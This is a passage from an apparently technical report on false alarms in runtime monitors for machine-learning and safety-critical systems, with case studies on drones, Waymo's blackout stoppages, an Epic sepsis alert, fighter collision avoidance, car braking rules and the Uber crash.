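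Guerin and colleagues deliberately disturbed the images, and a real car could drive on after a few seconds, so the 80% does not predict what would happen on real roads. The safety result also rests on few accidents, since the published shares correspond to about eight without the monitor and four with it. If these runs were a random sample, the monitor could plausibly prevent anywhere from 16% to 84% of accidents.

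### Rejecting a safe landing site

In the pedestrian test, the only harm from a false alarm was lost driving time, because the researchers counted a stopped car as safe. A false alarm could itself cause danger in another of their tests, in which a drone loses its navigation over a city and has to land. A neural network labels each pixel of a photograph as road, building, low vegetation or another category, and the drone selects circular sites that appear to contain no roads or buildings. The monitor re-examines each site at higher resolution and rejects any in which it finds a road or building pixel. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

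Guerin and colleagues used 70 aerial photographs and five altered versions of each. They did not compute an availability cost, because the only purpose of an emergency landing is to protect people. The monitor removed 80.5% of the hazard when judged by how well it rejected unsafe sites, but only about a third when judged by the safety of the place where the drone landed, with a safety gain of 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212.

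The researchers attribute the difference to false alarms. Suppose the drone is above a busy road and the only safe site nearby is a lawn. If the monitor rejects the lawn, the drone parachutes onto the road. The safety gain is negative in such cases, although it remained positive on average over the whole test. A measure that ignores false alarms would not show this loss and would give a perfect score to a monitor that rejected every site.

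### Adding more monitors

A designer can try to catch more errors by running several monitors and falling back if any of them raises an alarm. The runway test of Dario and colleagues, published in April 2026, shows how quickly the availability cost can accumulate:

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Network's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
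| The same, plus position check | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| The same, plus position and image checks | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The safety gain from combining the monitors is nearly the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors detect different problems. But the monitor of internal values raises fewer than two false alarms for each error it catches. Adding the position check produces about four more false alarms for each additional error caught, and adding the image check produces nearly five.

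The three monitors together catch about half of the errors, but they reject 41% of all images to do so. Many of the rejected images would not have led to errors, so those that pass are only slightly more reliable. With all three monitors, 17.7% of the images that pass lead to errors, compared with 20.2% of images when there are no monitors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the remaining availability is too low for safety-critical use.

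In a second test, Dario and colleagues degraded the images artificially. In the heaviest fog, the program handled 71% of the images correctly, but the image check rejected 94% of those, along with 96% of the images the program got wrong. They consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable for a single aircraft that can land elsewhere, but fog can cover an airport for hours, and then every aircraft with this monitor would need its fallback at the same time.

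### When the fallback causes more harm than it prevents

Even a fairly safe fallback can do more harm than good if the system uses it often enough. With the improved traffic sign classifier from the beginning, the monitor catches 9 of the 10 errors in 10,000 signs and raises about 509 alarms. If one in ten uncaught errors would cause harm, the monitor prevents 0.9 harms. But if the fallback is a sudden stop that causes harm twice in every 1,000 uses, for instance through a rear-end collision, the 509 stops cause about 1.02 harms. The road would then be slightly safer without the monitor.

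The balance depends on how often the classifier errs. The following table includes the older classifier, which gets 2% of signs wrong, and a higher alarm threshold for the new one, using the same bell curves as before:

| Per 10,000 signs | Older classifier | New classifier, same threshold | New classifier, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Alarms | 670 | 509 | 107 |
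| Harms without monitor | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Harms prevented by monitor | 18 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Harms caused by fallback | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.21 |
| Harms with monitor | 3.34 | 1.12 | 0.49 |

With the older classifier, the monitor is clearly worthwhile. When the classifier improves, the harm the monitor can prevent drops by 95%, but the harm from the fallback drops by only about a quarter, because most alarms were already false. Raising the threshold lets more errors through but still halves the total harm compared with having no monitor. A designer who improves the classifier should therefore set the threshold again, even if nothing is wrong with the monitor.

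In general, the monitor reduces harm only if

$$\text{harm per fallback} < \text{share of alarms that are true} \times \text{harm per error}$$

For the new classifier at the old threshold, 1.8% of alarms are true and 10% of errors cause harm, so the fallback must cause harm fewer than 1.8 times in 1,000 uses to prevent more harm than it causes. For the older classifier, the limit is 27 times in 1,000. If the fallback prevents only half the harm from the errors it catches, both limits halve.

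These harm figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because the harm depends on the circumstances. Stopping in an empty car park is almost harmless, but stopping on a motorway in fog may be more dangerous than the error that set off the alarm.

### Planning the fallback in advance

One way to make a fallback less dangerous is to avoid situations where using it would be dangerous. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that does this for robots that use a neural network for vision. It is based on model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, and then plans again.

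The engineer first defines a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can remain safe without its vision network. For a delivery drone, this might be standing on the ground away from the road. The controller then computes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the network to pursue the task. The fallback plan uses only sensors that would still work if the network failed, and must reach the recovery set despite wind and despite errors in the network's current estimates, up to stated limits.

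Both plans must start with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm after that action, the robot has already carried out the first step of the fallback plan and can complete the rest. If there is no alarm, the controller computes a new pair of plans. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe as long as a valid pair exists at the start and the monitor raises its alarm no later than the first network error that exceeds the limits.

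In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must never land. With the new controller, it slowed before the road and crossed only after finding a path from which it could still reach safe ground. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing site only after the drone's vision failed, brought it down on the road. In another simulation, the drone lost its vision during a landing. The new controller made it climb away, while an ordinary controller that assumed reliable vision crashed it.

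The drone simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning and not the alarm. They also show that this kind of safety makes the drone slow down before every road it crosses, even without an alarm.

Sinha and colleagues tested the controller with an imperfect monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained the aircraft's vision network on 40,000 images of clear mornings and then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs, using a conformal method that limits misses, and tested it on 900 others. Even when they limited misses to 5%, the monitor raised almost no alarms in runs where the network's errors stayed within the permitted limits.

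With a 10% limit on misses, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of those that stopped would have left it if they had continued, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. Hardly any of these were false alarms in the test's sense, because the network's estimate was badly off, but a bad estimate doesn't always steer an aircraft off the runway.

Two simplifications make the fallback look better than it might be in practice. The controller cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a real aircraft would need someone to restart or move it. The test also counted an aircraft as safe if it stayed on the runway, even if it had stopped where another aircraft needed to land.

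### When a correct alarm is not worth acting on

A fallback can also cost more than it prevents when the alarm is correct. Suppose a system's failure rate has risen to $p_1$. The fallback fails less often, at a rate $p_f$, but each task it handles costs an extra $f$, measured as a fraction of the cost of one failure. Switching to the fallback pays only if

$$f < p_1 - p_f$$

If the system now fails on 8% of tasks and a human fails on 1%, human review is worthwhile only if reviewing a task costs less than 7% of what a failure costs.

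deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, an October 2026 paper on regulating AI systems, derives this rule and illustrates it with a simulation. A system handles 2,000 tasks and fails on 2% of the first 1,000. Its failure rate then rises to 8% or 20%. A monitor watches for the change and, when it raises an alarm, passes all remaining tasks to a fallback that fails 1% of the time. The total loss below counts failures plus the cost of the fallback, averaged over 2,000 repetitions:

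| Failure rate after the change | Cost of fallback per task | Loss without monitor | Loss with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.06 | 100.2 | 97.9 |
| 8% | 0.08 | 100.2 | 102.5 |
| 8% | 0.30 | 100.2 | 153.2 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 219.9 | 182.2 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 219.9 | 229.4 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 219.9 | 323.9 |

The monitor reduced the number of failures in every row, from about 220 to 41 after the large change and from about 100 to 84 after the small one. But the total loss rose in four of the six rows, which an official who counted only failures would miss. deVadoss therefore argues that incident reports should include how often a system falls back and what each fallback costs.

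The monitor took 55 tasks on average to detect the large change. It detected the small change in only 45% of the repetitions, after about 490 tasks. When the fallback cost 0.30 per task, this low detection rate limited the loss after the small change, and a faster monitor would have made the loss even larger.

This study uses only artificial data, so it illustrates the rule but does not test it on a real system. The rule assumes that the fallback costs the same for each task, however many arrive at once. When a limited number of people provide the fallback, a sudden rise in demand can greatly raise the cost of each request.

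### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer. The assistant can advise the car but does not drive it.

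Waymo (2026) describes how this arrangement broke down in a filing to the California regulator. The first lights failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help.

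Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published three days after the blackout began, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the first day. Not all of the 1,593 long stops occurred at dark signals, but even if they had, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

Delays can grow much faster than the number of requests. Suppose 20 assistants each need one minute to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. At 600 requests an hour, most cars get an answer almost immediately. At 1,500 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and after one hour a car that asks for help waits about 15 minutes. Multiplying the number of requests by 2.5 has multiplied the time each one takes by about 15. Waiting cars also obstruct other cars, which may then need help themselves.

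Waymo's real capacity for remote assistance is only partly known. The company has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to testimony at a March 2026 hearing reported by The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

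### Who bore the cost

Much of the disruption affected people who were not using the taxis. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews on two calls, and one public transport vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold.

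An availability cost based on Waymo's completed trips would not include any of this. In Guerin and colleagues' terms, a delayed ambulance reduces the safety gain if the safety score covers people outside the car.

The confirmation requests' share of the disruption is harder to determine. SFMTA notes that the cars' effects are difficult to separate from the blackout's, and that its staff recorded incidents incompletely because they had more urgent work. One of the fire crews met a stationary Waymo car at about 2:20 p.m., well before the backlog that Waymo describes. Traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour also caused some of the long stops.

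The streets did not clear immediately when Waymo suspended its service. Reported incidents peaked afterward, between 6 and 8 p.m. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo noted in its filing that some of the cars it retrieved had parked out of the way of traffic.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the problem an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account, since each car did what its designers intended. Their plan worked during smaller outages, when few cars needed help at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Axios that power cuts are so common in California that the company should have foreseen the problem.

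In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the lawyer Bryant Walker Smith questions whether the cars had a proper fallback. A self-driving car that cannot continue should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith argues that this term should have a minimum standard, and contrasts reaching such a condition with pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not. He also suspects that companies manage their queues of requests badly. If one stationary taxi blocks several others, for example, an assistant should release it first, but this is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

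An intersection is not a recovery set, in Sinha and colleagues' terms. A car could choose a safe place to wait before it requests help, or pull over if no answer arrives within a minute. Either rule would make a delayed answer less harmful to everyone else, although a car already surrounded by traffic may have nowhere to go.

The earlier argument for using error bounds was that a whole fleet may fail at once. The blackout complicates that argument because a whole fleet may also become cautious at once, and a fallback that is harmless for one car can then block traffic across a city.

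### A request for help is not always a false alarm

The published figures do not support counting the confirmation requests as false alarms. A car that asks for confirmation has not rejected its reading of the intersection, and the request is a false alarm only if the car could safely have acted on that reading without asking.

Waymo reports that over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This doesn't show that the cars could have gone at once, because an assistant may have given useful advice in the meantime, or a dangerous driver may have passed. Some of the cars were stuck in traffic, not waiting for an answer. Waymo says that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain whether the assistance was necessary. To calculate a false-alarm rate, we would need to know how many requests the cars made and how often the assistant's answer changed what the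 car did. The filing gives neither figure, so both the false-alarm rate and the safety gain from the requests are unknown.

Waymo's response suggests that it considered many of the requests unnecessary. The company said it had introduced them "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported from the March hearing that Waymo can also now tell its cars when there is a regional outage, so that they no longer need to contact an assistant at dark signals.

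This change can reduce requests without making the cars less careful on ordinary days. Suppose that normally one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the car mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. About half of its "dark signal" readings are then wrong, so it has good reason to ask for confirmation. If 90% of the signals in an area are dark, only about one such reading in 90,000 is wrong. Information about the outage therefore makes most of these confirmations unnecessary. Some requests may still be justified, because that information does not show whether other drivers will take their turn.

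Making cars more willing to proceed also has risks, which a count of stoppages does not measure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. In both cases the dangerous error was to keep driving, though these faults may have nothing to do with the change at dark signals.

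## How many false alarms will operators and regulators accept?

A driver, nurse or pilot who has checked twenty alarms and found nothing may respond slowly to the next one, ignore it, or switch the monitor off. Safety researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, or alarm fatigue. If the effect is strong, a designer who lowers the alarm threshold to catch more errors may prevent less harm, because people stop acting on the alarms. Most of the evidence comes from alarms about aircraft, patients and obstacles, not classifier errors, but people face much the same decision when they hear either kind of alarm.

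### Ignoring alarms in the laboratory

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms. The others tended to respond to all alarms or none.

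This habit would waste most of the value of the traffic sign monitor described at the beginning, where 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) are true. A driver who responds to 27% of the alarms without knowing which are true acts on about 48 of those 180. Together, the monitor and driver catch only about a quarter of the classifier's errors, instead of 90%. Real drivers should do better, since they can look at the road before deciding.

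Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means trusting the system when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for faults in a second system. As one would expect, misses appeared to reduce only reliance, and false alarms reduced compliance. But false alarms also reduced reliance, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did.

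The usual preference for false alarms over misses may still be right where mistakes cause harm, although this result seems to contradict it. The students' mistakes harmed nobody, but in a power station one missed fault could do more harm than a great many slow responses. The experiment does show that false alarms affect how people behave when no alarm is sounding, as well as taking time to check.

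Ignoring alarms can also have benefits. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a cockpit display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less often and did better on the flying task, probably because they had more attention left for it. Whether this is a net benefit depends on how many true alerts they also ignored.

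### Do air traffic controllers stop responding?

Air traffic control computers warn controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close (a conflict alert) or when one is flying too low. Researchers have measured how many of these alerts are unnecessary:

| Source | Alert | Share false or unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues, five en-route facilities | Conflict | 47% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues, en-route facilities | Conflict | 62% |
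| Friedman-Berg and colleagues, en-route facilities | Low altitude | 91% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues, facilities near airports | Conflict | 44% |
| Diack and colleagues, a West African centre | Conflict | 99.4% |

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks from the time around each of 497 conflict alerts to see whether the alert was true and whether an aircraft then changed course. Facilities with more false alerts had neither more missing or late responses to true alerts nor more cases in which aircraft came too close. More missing or late responses would be expected if controllers had learned to ignore alerts.

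The radar tracks show that controllers often acted before the alert sounded, because they had already seen the conflict on their screens. This may explain why the study found no cry-wolf effect, since an alert that mostly confirms what a controller knows can be wrong half the time without doing much damage. The finding doesn't carry over to a monitor whose user has no other way to notice the problem, such as a driver who is not watching the road. The study also compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a weak effect.

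*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated the share of unnecessary alerts partly from how often and how quickly controllers responded. This is a reasonable way to measure the burden on controllers, but it cannot test for the cry-wolf effect, because if controllers had begun to ignore true alerts, some of those alerts would have been counted as unnecessary.

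The West African figure comes from *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024). Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months and judged 313 false. At about one a day, the alerts took up little time. But a controller who relied on experience would have had almost no reason to believe the next one, since the whole centre had only two true alerts in those 11 months.

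In a report on air traffic control alarms for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Ruskin, Rice and Corvin nevertheless warn that alerts can make controllers respond more slowly and less often. The laboratory results support that warning, but the 2009 radar data do not. The two are compatible if the cry-wolf effect is strong only where people depend on the alarm for information.

### A sepsis alert in American hospitals

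Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, which supplies medical record software to many American hospitals, sells a program that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. The usual fallback is for a nurse or doctor to examine the patient.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated the program at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They studied 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and used a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. Counting at most one alert per stay, their results work out as follows:

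| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. It did better than random alerts, but much worse than Epic had reported. A patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a patient without it, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's documentation.

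Many of the correct alerts gave staff no new information. Only 183 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up. If checking an alert takes five minutes, that is about three hours of work per patient, which may be reasonable for an earlier diagnosis of a disease that often kills. The false alarms alone are therefore not enough reason to reject the program. The larger problem is that it missed two thirds of the cases despite all the alarms, and a hospital that lowered the threshold to find them would have had to accept many more alarms.

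The alert burden also changed when the patient population changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these patients were seriously ill, so not all the extra alerts were false. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Michigan hospital switched the alert off in April 2020 because of spurious alarms.

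Another hospital system got better results with the same program. In a randomised trial in an emergency department in Cleveland, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) sent the alerts for about half of 598 patients to both doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours for patients whose alerts reached staff and 3.0 hours for the others. The trial gave specific people the job of responding, without making the score more accurate, and assigning that job may matter as much as the false-alarm rate.

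Epic released a revised version in 2022. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022) reports that the company now advises hospitals to train the program on their own patients before using it. This training should reduce errors caused by differences between hospitals, but it will not by itself make the warnings earlier.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how early the original program's warnings came, again with Michigan patients. With scores from the whole stay, a patient with sepsis had an 87% chance of scoring higher than one without. With scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the chance was 62%. With scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, an early sign that the doctor suspects an infection, it was 53%, close to the 50% that guessing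 would give. Much of the program's apparent accuracy probably came from signs in the record that doctors already suspected an infection. A hospital that evaluates a newer version should therefore count only the alerts that come before staff begin to act.

### Fighter aircraft and lift doors

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up, and saved the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system's designers decided when it should act.

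The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". They put preventing collisions last even though a miss can kill the pilot and destroy the aircraft, which under the cost rule for thresholds would seem to favour intervening at the slightest doubt. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a component it depends on has failed. The designers accepted that it might miss a collision in each of these situations.

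To decide how long the system could wait before starting a recovery, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured the time left before a recovery would only just clear the ground. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

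Auto GCAS can wait this long because it repeatedly calculates the path of a recovery and acts when that path would come within a safety buffer of the mapped terrain. The prediction is good because the aircraft's speed and position are known accurately and the recovery is always the same manoeuvre. The earlier bell curves for dangerous and safe moments are therefore far apart. A monitor on an image classifier seldom has such a clear way to tell when it must act.

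The designers' caution about false alarms came partly from what pilots might do in response. One pilot in a study of the system's introduction predicted that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To see why this would matter, suppose a sensitive setting prevents 95% of crashes into the ground and a stricter one prevents 90%. If one pilot in ten responds to the sensitive setting by switching the system off, it prevents only 85.5%. The stricter setting prevents more crashes if the sensitive one leads more than about 5% of pilots to switch the system off.

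Pilots could still switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this helped pilots trust it. For low flying, pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers, which gives less protection but avoids needless recoveries. Test pilots also trusted the system more when they knew that it was 98% reliable.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a lift. If the door sensor wrongly detects a person, the doors reopen and the passengers lose a few seconds, but if it misses a person, the doors may close on that person. A lift designer can therefore accept many false alarms to make misses rare. Passengers also can't easily disable the sensor, so their annoyance doesn't reduce the protection.

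### What aviation guidance requires

Certification rules for large aircraft in the United States set very strict limits on dangerous failures. Hobbs and colleagues explain that "extremely improbable" means about one in a billion flight hours. There is no comparable figure for unnecessary alerts. The rule on cockpit alerts, section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations, requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and to prevent inappropriate ones.

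The FAA's guidance on that rule distinguishes two kinds of unnecessary alert. A false alert results from a failure in the alerting system, such as a broken sensor. A nuisance alert is inappropriate in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed. Most of the false alarms in this report would be nuisance alerts by that definition, because they result from the chosen threshold and better maintenance would not remove them.

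Run-time assurance, the approach behind Auto GCAS, lets engineers use a controller they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, by adding a simpler monitor and a backup controller. In their tutorial on the approach, Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from nuisance as one property of a good design. The backup should restrict the main controller as little as possible and take over only when necessary. They suggest measuring how often and for how long the backup is in control, how strongly it changes the commands, and how early it steps in.

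Conservative mathematics can cause more false alarms. Engineers may calculate in advance a set of states from which the backup can certainly keep the aircraft safe. For complex aircraft, the set they can prove safe may be much smaller than the true one, so the backup takes over in many situations that are not dangerous. Simulating the recovery during flight avoids some of these false alarms, but it relies on predictions that become less accurate further into the future.

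The tutorial gives no general limit on false alarms. It recommends studying each system separately to find its acceptable rates of false alarms and misses, as with the 1995 flights for Auto GCAS. This is sensible, since the acceptable rates for fighters and lifts differ, but it gives the builder of a new machine learning monitor no target.

### Two false-alarm tests for new cars

The United States adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024, known as FMVSS 127. It requires new cars to brake by themselves when a collision is imminent, and it also limits unnecessary braking. The text of *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the Code of Federal Regulations treats the two errors very differently:

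| | Tests for misses | Tests for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A stopped, slower or braking car ahead; pedestrians in several positions | A steel plate on the road; a gap between two parked cars |
| Speed of the car | Various speeds from 10 to 100 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Light | Daylight, plus darkness for some pedestrian tests | Daylight |
| To pass | No collision | Less than 0.25 g of extra braking |

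The steel plate is the kind that road crews lay over trenches. Some older sensors mistook such plates for obstacles. The parked cars stand 4.5 metres apart, and the tested car drives between them. The limit of 0.25 g is a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and braking at that rate slows a car by about 9 km/h each second.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, records the arguments about these tests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Several carmakers and suppliers objected that two situations reveal little about false alarms on real roads, that modern sensors no longer have the weaknesses the tests check for, and that a manufacturer could program a car to pass. NHTSA replied that being unable to test every situation was no reason to test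 none. It kept the tests as a minimum and to stop old faults from returning.

The tests can expose a car with a known fault, but they do not measure how often it will brake unnecessarily in use. Even if a car passed over 30 different plates without braking, the exact binomial bound would show only that it brakes for fewer than about one plate in ten. The test would not measure how often it brakes for shadows, bridges or oncoming lorries.

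Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, wanted no unnecessary braking, because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and it could confuse a driver. NHTSA kept the 0.25 g limit because engineers cannot easily distinguish very light braking from wind or tyre friction, and because braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash. The standard therefore allows weak false braking however often it occurs, but does not allow even one strong false intervention in the two test situations.

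The regulator also considered requiring cars to store data whenever automatic braking reduced their speed by more than 20 km/h. These records could have been used to estimate a real false-alarm rate. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera images, which most current cars could not process and store. The regulator left the requirement out, though it can still ask manufacturers for data during an investigation.

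Unlike fighter pilots, drivers will have almost no way to switch the system off. The standard forbids an off switch except in police vehicles and a few special modes, such as towing, and the system must normally be on again the next time the car starts. This keeps annoyed drivers from losing the protection, but it also means manufacturers can't use switch-offs as a sign that their threshold could be too low. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that John Bozzella, the head of the carmakers' main trade group, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

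His group challenged the rule in federal court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. On 24 November 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the regulator proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The change is not yet final, despite the title, and the public has 60 days to comment.

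The stated reason for the delay is that, in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. A carmaker may try to pass the high-speed tests just by making its system more sensitive, which could cause more false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it endangers road users.

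### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

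| Time before impact | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle | 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software changed its classification several times | 44–45 mph |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay | 43 mph |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, a warning sounded and the car began to slow gently | 40 mph |
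| 0 | Impact | 39 mph |

Uber had added the delay, which it called action suppression, because the software sometimes detected dangers that were not there and the car then made unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software delayed hard braking while it checked the danger and looked for another path, and the operator had time to take over. If hard braking could still prevent a collision afterwards, the car would brake hard. If not, it would only warn the operator and slow gradually, even though hard braking could still have reduced the force of the impact.

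The delay alone does not explain the death, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With the limit but no delay, it would still have reached that point at about 35 mph. With neither, braking at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken about 26 metres to stop the car, so it would have reached that point at roughly 17 mph. Herzberg would then have had a much better chance of surviving, and might even have had time to step clear.

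The software lost more time in the four seconds before the delay. Each time it changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A more sensitive alarm threshold would have helped only if the software had estimated some risk of hitting her during those seconds, and for most of them it did not expect a collision.

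Uber also relied on the operator as a fallback, but she was looking at her phone. Investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and they also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar might interfere with Uber's. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident with its system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit at below 10 mph in the other three.

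The report gives no rate of false alarms with or without the delay, so we cannot compare the harm the delay prevented with the harm it caused. The case is therefore weak evidence about how many false alarms are acceptable in a car, but better evidence about how to reduce them. Auto GCAS also waits, but it calculates how long it can safely wait and then acts with full force. Uber's software waited for one second regardless of how much time was left. Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when it could not prevent a collision.

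### Unexpected braking in Tesla cars

Tesla drivers have complained of the opposite fault, sudden braking for no visible reason. In February 2022, the American regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers said the braking happened while driver assistance was on, sometimes repeatedly during one trip. None of these complaints mentioned a crash or an injury. By May, the regulator had received 758 complaints.

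The initial figure is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but it is a poor measure of the false alarm rate. Most drivers who experience unexpected braking probably don't report it to a regulator, and some reports may concern justified braking. The case does show that a regulator may treat false alarms as a possible safety defect before anyone has been hurt. A few months earlier, Tesla had recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking.

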